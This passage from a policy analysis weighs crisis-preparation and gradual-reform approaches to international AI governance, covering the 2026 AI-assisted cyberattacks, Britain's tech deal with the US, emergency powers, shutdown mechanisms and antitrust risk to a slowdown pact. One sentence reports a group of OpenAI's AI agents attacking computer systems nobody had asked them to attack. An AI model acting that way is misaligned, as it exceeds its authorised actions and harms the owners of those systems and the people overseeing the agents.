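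Wilkinson and colleagues answer these objections by calling preparation for a crisis "explicitly second-best". They would prefer states and companies to agree on rules in advance but think this is out of reach for now, and they claim only that preparation may improve the odds of a good response. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of having only three cases, because preparation can be worth the money even if crises seldom lead to good rules, as long as it costs little compared with the damage from a badly handled crisis. It is a weaker answer to the worry that governments may use the prospect of a future crisis as an excuse to put off difficult negotiations.

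### Gradual reform as an alternative

Roberts and colleagues expect more from steady work on existing institutions. They describe AI governance as a weak "regime complex", meaning a set of overlapping bodies with no central authority and little coordination. In a stronger one, the bodies would share information, align their targets and have ways to settle conflicts with each other. This arrangement lets work continue in one forum while another is stuck. The OECD, for example, could publish indicators and rankings of national AI policies, which would put peer pressure on governments with poor results. The G20 could commission some of this work, which would help address the objection that the OECD is mostly European.

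They are sceptical of a single powerful agency modelled on the IAEA. That agency dates from 1957 but gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It also benefited from broad agreement that nuclear weapons threatened human survival, and no such agreement exists about AI.

Roberts and colleagues also take a much more hopeful view of climate policy. After the Copenhagen conference of 2009 failed, attention shifted from one central agreement to action at many levels, including by local governments and companies, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change supplying the science. They see this as a precedent for AI, though they concede that AI involves more competition between states and that participants can break their promises. They judge cooperation by whether it continues and builds on itself, while Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether it is adequate to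 the problem. The second test seems more appropriate for frontier AI if a single failure could be catastrophic, since gradual improvement might then come too late.

The two approaches overlap a good deal in practice. If crises mostly empower institutions that already exist, as the financial crisis did, strengthening those institutions is also a way to prepare for a crisis. The approaches differ mainly on whether gradual work can ever lead to binding limits on frontier AI without a shock. So far events support the view of Wilkinson and colleagues, because the summits and UN meetings since 2024 have produced only voluntary commitments.

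### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

AI-assisted cyberattacks rose sharply about six months after Wilkinson and colleagues published their paper, so the analysis below, which applies their conditions to these attacks, is not theirs.

Britain's NCSC announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using AI-driven hacking software, originally made for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In Japan, leaks over about half a year exposed the records of a cumulative total of some 260 million people, more than twice the country's population. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on Nippon.com, attacks on company systems there rose explosively from October, and many of the attackers used AI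 tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned on 5 December of campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide, in several critical infrastructure sectors. "Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration has told agencies to use for AI.

Of the conditions, the attacks best meet the need for trusted expertise. The NCSC is far better established than it was in 2017. Japan had set up a National Cybersecurity Office the year before, and it sent instructions to ministries in October to pass on to local bodies and companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks*. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the US federal cybersecurity agency has responded to "numerous" attacks involving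 automated AI tools.

The causes are only partly clear. Experts understand the methods well, and the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It is less clear who is responsible. The FBI identified no one in its December announcement, though it had warned earlier that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the most prominent of the hacking tools. If some governments are behind the attacks, they have a reason to resist any joint investigation.

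It is also doubtful that all major powers share the harm. The known victims include American agencies, Japanese companies and the European Commission, but there is no comparable public account of damage in China. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) noted in September that the chair of the Financial Stability Board and China's top intelligence official had both voiced concern about AI and cybersecurity. But the Chinese official was warning about American models, so officials in both countries can be alarmed without seeing a common threat.

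There are more international institutions to work through than in 2017. All UN members can now meet in a permanent forum on state behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly has adopted the cybercrime treaty. But neither controls the release of AI models. Attackers can now get capable models cheaply, and a rule aimed at that change might have to restrict open models or the resale of access. Companies that publish their models, many of them Chinese, would have strong reasons to oppose such a rule.

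So far the attacks have been framed mostly as a national problem. Japan's ruling party spoke of "a state of emergency in cyber space" (Stanciuc, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*, 2026), and in November the government announced an emergency package (Associated Press, *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks*, 2026). The NCSC's advice to get the basics right is sensible, but it presents the attacks as a problem for each organisation to fix and gives diplomats little reason to negotiate. The damage has also come from many separate breaches, which are a weaker focusing event than a single disaster would be.

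Given these conditions, the most likely outcome is stronger national defences and little new international law, as happened after WannaCry. The Manchester Compact, which Burnham proposed just after one such attack, may be an exception, and its timing fits the idea that a shock can put an international agreement on the agenda. But even on Burnham's timetable, the G20 would not sign until November 2027, and attention to the attacks may well have faded by then.

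## What governments and companies should each do in advance

In an AI emergency, a government would need computing power, people who understand the models, and records of how those models had failed before. Companies have most of all three, so many of the preparations that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend fall to companies, and governments cannot complete some of their own without company help.

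### The imbalance between companies and states

Wilkinson and colleagues use spending figures to illustrate the gap between governments and companies. By one industry estimate, the largest cloud companies were to invest $527 billion in 2026, mostly in infrastructure. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for two years, less than the major AI companies spend in a week. The digital industry reportedly increased its spending on lobbying in Brussels by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

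These sums measure different things. The first is a year's worldwide investment by several companies, some of it for customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The second pays for one law in one region, and the third paid for one testing body. Checking a model also costs far less than building one, so a regulator does not have to match a developer's budget. The figures show that companies can outbid governments for the same engineers and chips, but not how much public money would be enough.

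More money would solve only part of the problem, because regulators mostly cannot make companies hand over training data, model designs or safety test results. Even with ten times the budget, an institute would still need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model, unless the law gave it the right to do so.

Companies can grant that access themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman, the head of OpenAI, said OpenAI would do the same. But a company can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily, and Amodei wants governments to make such access compulsory for the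 other frontier companies.

### Britain's technology deal with the United States

The US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025 shows how a state can come to depend on foreign companies. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes it as an informal memorandum covering nuclear energy, quantum technology, AI research, shared AI standards and the export of data centres and models. American firms announced investments alongside it, which Wilkinson's article for Just Security puts at $200 billion and describes as going into British AI. Much of that money was probably for other purposes, because Kirkwood counts only £31 billion from technology companies, most of it for AI infrastructure.

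Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called the deal a "generational" advance in relations with the US that would bring jobs and benefit healthcare and science. The deal also promised continued access to American frontier models. Wilkinson agrees in part, accepting that Britain badly needs economic change, that access to the leading models is useful, and that trying to compete with the US and China would be futile.

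Wilkinson objects that Britain gave up more control than it had to. Its strong research, skilled people and valuable public data put it in a relatively strong bargaining position, but it acted as though weakness were inevitable. Most of the companies involved are American and could crowd out British competitors. The deal also refers to American firms using British datasets such as Biobank, a large store of health data. Wilkinson compares this to the 2023 contract for the American company Palantir to build a data platform for the National Health Service, which the British Medical Association called "deeply worrying". Oracle, another American company, promised $5 billion to expand the AI infrastructure it provides to the British government. Wilkinson calls the result a "premature – but not irreversible" sacrifice of sovereignty over AI.

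The claim about bargaining strength is the weakest part of this argument. Britain is strong in research and data but lacks enough computing power and frontier companies, both of which the US can supply. Wilkinson does not identify better terms that Washington would have accepted.

The article describes what other countries have done but doesn't list remedies. Taiwan and the Netherlands specialise in parts of the AI supply chain that others need, and EU members are building shared computing facilities. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends enough computing capacity in the UK to run AI for critical services, safe use of health data in AI development, and joint projects with allies, including common cloud standards in NATO so that members can avoid depending on one supplier.

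The deal stalled almost at once. According to Kirkwood, the two governments disagreed about food standards, online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax, a 2 percent levy on the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. Talks restarted in February 2026, but in July Chatham House described the deal as reportedly on hold. By late October it had only partly revived, and companies had abandoned some of their investments.

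Britain has kept the tax, and in June 2026 it banned under-16s from social media despite American objections, so it has not yet traded away its power to regulate, though it is under pressure to do so. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reported that, days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats told Trump officials that Burnham would not target American technology firms. Burnham's government has since said it is willing to discuss the tax. In September it also agreed a separate deal with the US on AI for defence (Koopman, 2026, *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal*). Peter Kyle, then business secretary, had suggested a similar technology partnership with the EU in June (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

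Britain would depend on American companies even without the memorandum. In 2026 the US temporarily limited access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, apparently at the president's sole discretion, and Chatham House says this alarmed Europeans. In a crisis, the British government could use emergency powers over a data centre in Britain, but not easily over a developer's headquarters in California. This is a stronger reason to have computing capacity in Britain than any hope of competing with the US.

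### What governments should prepare

The most ambitious recommendation is an off-the-shelf agreement, a treaty or protocol that states draft in advance and adopt quickly when a crisis makes it politically possible. Wilkinson and colleagues take the 2016 Kigali Amendment as their model. It added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments were willing to agree. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the draft with speeding up protection of the ozone layer, but HFCs do little harm to ozone. The amendment matters mainly because HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases.

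Such a draft needs a fixed core of agreed wording, obligations and ways of carrying them out. The rest should come in modules, so that governments can pick the parts that suit the crisis and amend them later. Existing bodies should do at least some of the monitoring and enforcement. In the Kigali negotiations, informal sessions let countries explore ideas without committing to an official position. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN's Global Dialogue could do the same for AI.

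Kigali is a better precedent for drafting than for enforcement, because it amended a treaty that every UN member had already joined, and AI has no equivalent. Wilkinson and colleagues also say the first draft should settle compliance and enforcement in general terms, which conflicts with their view that drafting can go ahead while states put off hard questions about enforcement, cost and sovereignty. For AI, one of those questions is whether China would admit inspectors. If the draft left this open, states would save time on wording but still have to settle the main dispute during an emergency.

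International organisations could prepare some procedures without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's digital technology office could write a protocol for cross-border incidents.

*Red lines* would trigger some of these procedures. Governments would agree beforehand which AI risks are unacceptable and what must happen when a line is crossed. Evidence that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon, for example, would trigger a duty to report the threat. More than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for global red lines in September 2025. Governments should find it easier to agree on a line that triggers a report than on one that triggers a shutdown, because a false alarm would do much less harm. In either case, someone has to decide whether a model has crossed the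 line, and the developer will usually hold the evidence.

At home, governments should write emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions fixed in advance. Officials could then demand data quickly on reasonable grounds, restrict an AI system for a limited time and contact other countries through channels such as Interpol. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts to set limits on these powers and governments to use them openly. The American restrictions on new models show why this matters, because companies and allies cannot predict or challenge the use of a power that depends on one leader's discretion. But an automatic trigger may miss an unfamiliar kind of crisis if it is precise, and it still leaves the decision to officials if it is vague.

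Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response, supplying technical judgement. Governments would also place institute staff close to political leaders and pay for the extra work. The institutes' international network could host rapid-response teams that diagnose a threat and help contain it. They would start with countries that already trust one another, such as members of the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. This is practical, but it leaves out China, whose cooperation would probably be necessary in a global crisis. Companies also give the institutes access voluntarily, and may share less if the institutes' advice could lead to a shutdown.

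Contact with rivals would instead go through diplomatic back-channels, like the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. This is already partly under way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed White House steps in September to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could move ahead while a treaty could not, probably because it doesn't require either side to open its models to inspection.

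Governments should also prepare to investigate crises together and announce jointly who or what caused them. Britain and the EU did this in 2024 when they blamed Russia for a cyber threat. A joint finding by allies sends a political signal, but it may not persuade the accused country or its friends. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend independent evidence and suggest that the institutes' network or the UN's Scientific Panel review what went wrong. They also recommend exercises in which officials practise both managing a crisis and explaining it to the public.

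Poorer countries would have the least capacity to respond and could be left out of the negotiations that follow. International institutions should therefore add crisis preparation to the technical help they already offer. Regional crisis hubs and shared facilities for monitoring and forensic work would save each country the cost of building its own, and the paper proposes a role for middle powers in this effort.

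### What companies should prepare

Companies should set up emergency lines to governments and to one another. Wilkinson and colleagues include energy, mining and telecommunications companies as well as AI developers, because a failure in one part of the supply chain can spread to the rest. Companies should also agree on the minimum information they will share in a crisis, building on the reporting framework that grew out of the G7's code of conduct. If they fear that sharing would help a competitor, they could send anonymous or combined reports that reveal patterns without exposing a particular product.

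Under the paper's proposals, companies need not share information that affects national security or competition. That exception could cover much of what a government would most want to know. For instance, a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards is a security matter, and news of it could send customers to a competitor.

Developers should also build ways to stop their systems. A *circuit breaker* interrupts a model when it starts to produce a dangerous kind of output, such as help with a chemical attack. A *kill switch* pauses or shuts down a whole system. Both work best when the developer runs the model on its own computers. A company that has published a model's weights cannot switch off copies that other people are running. A shutdown can also cause harm if hospitals and banks rely on the system, so companies would need to plan for partial shutdowns and replacement services.

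Until governments can see inside these systems, outside groups could watch how models behave through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators look for unusual trading before they inspect a firm. Wilkinson and colleagues admit this would give only a partial view. They also want investment in technology that would make rules easier to enforce, such as chips that report where and how someone is using them. They list "access and verification mechanisms" among their technical measures but do not explain how these would work.

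### Whether rivals can cooperate

The company protocols depend on rivals cooperating voluntarily, and Wilkinson and colleagues concede that current competition and politics are highly unfavourable to this. They suggest presenting the protocols as apolitical and stability as a shared business interest. Their recommendations do not discuss antitrust law, which became a serious difficulty six months after they published the paper.

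On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons included an attack by a group of OpenAI's AI agents on computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and AI's growing role in building its own successors. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging". The Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes the request for the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

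Altman supported the aim but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, violating the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. They want triple damages and a court order. Their case rests almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as a sign that the companies went ahead anyway. Huamani (2026) notes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*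 that the plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own.

These are allegations, and publicly supporting a slowdown does not necessarily mean agreeing to one. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because it uses a company's request for legal clarity as evidence against that company. Good intentions may also be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

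The legal risk varies by recommendation. Companies that agree to withdraw models at the same time are limiting what they sell, which is not true when one warns another about a dangerous flaw. Wilkinson and colleagues ask for "synchronized responses" that could include shutdowns, and a government order would be a safer basis for these than a private agreement. One argument against a broad exemption is that companies could use safety talks to protect their profits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for such an exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for the talks.

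A company that acts alone avoids the antitrust problem but bears the whole commercial cost. Anthropic has since promised that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. The promise at least suggests how little a company may feel able to give up while its rivals continue.

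The White House has brought AI companies together without making their promises binding. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In Basu's summary (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), its terms are to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, confirms that the accord creates no legal duties, though the administration was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

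Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated more successfully over cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and brought forward the replacement of their own vulnerable systems to the first half of 2027. They said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

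This is close to what Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, and it happened before any public disaster. It was also an unusually easy case. The flaws were in mathematics everyone uses, so neither company had to admit a fault in its own product, and both needed the repair. Neither agreed to sell less or to develop models more slowly. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, calls the joint statement rare. A harder test would be a company reporting a dangerous failure in its own model when its competitors had none to report.

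The statement mentions reports only to the US government. If other governments must learn of such a discovery from Washington or from a public announcement, they have less time to protect their own systems. Sharing emergency information only with a company's home government would leave countries like Britain dependent in the way Wilkinson describes.

### Duties without an enforcer or a funder

The table sets out who could enforce each group of recommendations and who would pay.

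| Duty | Who must act | Enforcer | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf agreements and red lines | Governments | None yet for frontier AI | Drafting is cheap; no funder for enforcement |
| Emergency powers | Governments | National courts and regulators | National budgets |
| Crisis role for safety institutes | Governments | Each government, for its own institute | National budgets; the paper gives no amount |
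| Back-channels and joint attribution | Governments | None | National budgets |
| Help for poorer countries | International institutions and middle powers | None | None named |
| Emergency information-sharing | Companies | None, except where national or EU law requires it | Companies |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Companies | None, unless national law requires them | Companies |
| Joint protocols among rivals | Companies | None, because they are non-binding | Companies |

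Help for poorer countries has no one to enforce it or fund it. International institutions would have to pay for it from aid programmes that are already losing American money, and the countries with the most to spend least need regional hubs. Middle powers could fund a shared facility if they expected to use it themselves, but the paper does not specify which of them should pay or how much.

The company duties are mostly funded but not enforced. Governments could make them enforceable without waiting for a treaty by requiring emergency reporting and tested shutdown plans under national law. Amodei has proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development. Such a law would cover most of the leading companies, but American officials would enforce it, and other governments would still need the US government to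 share what it learned.
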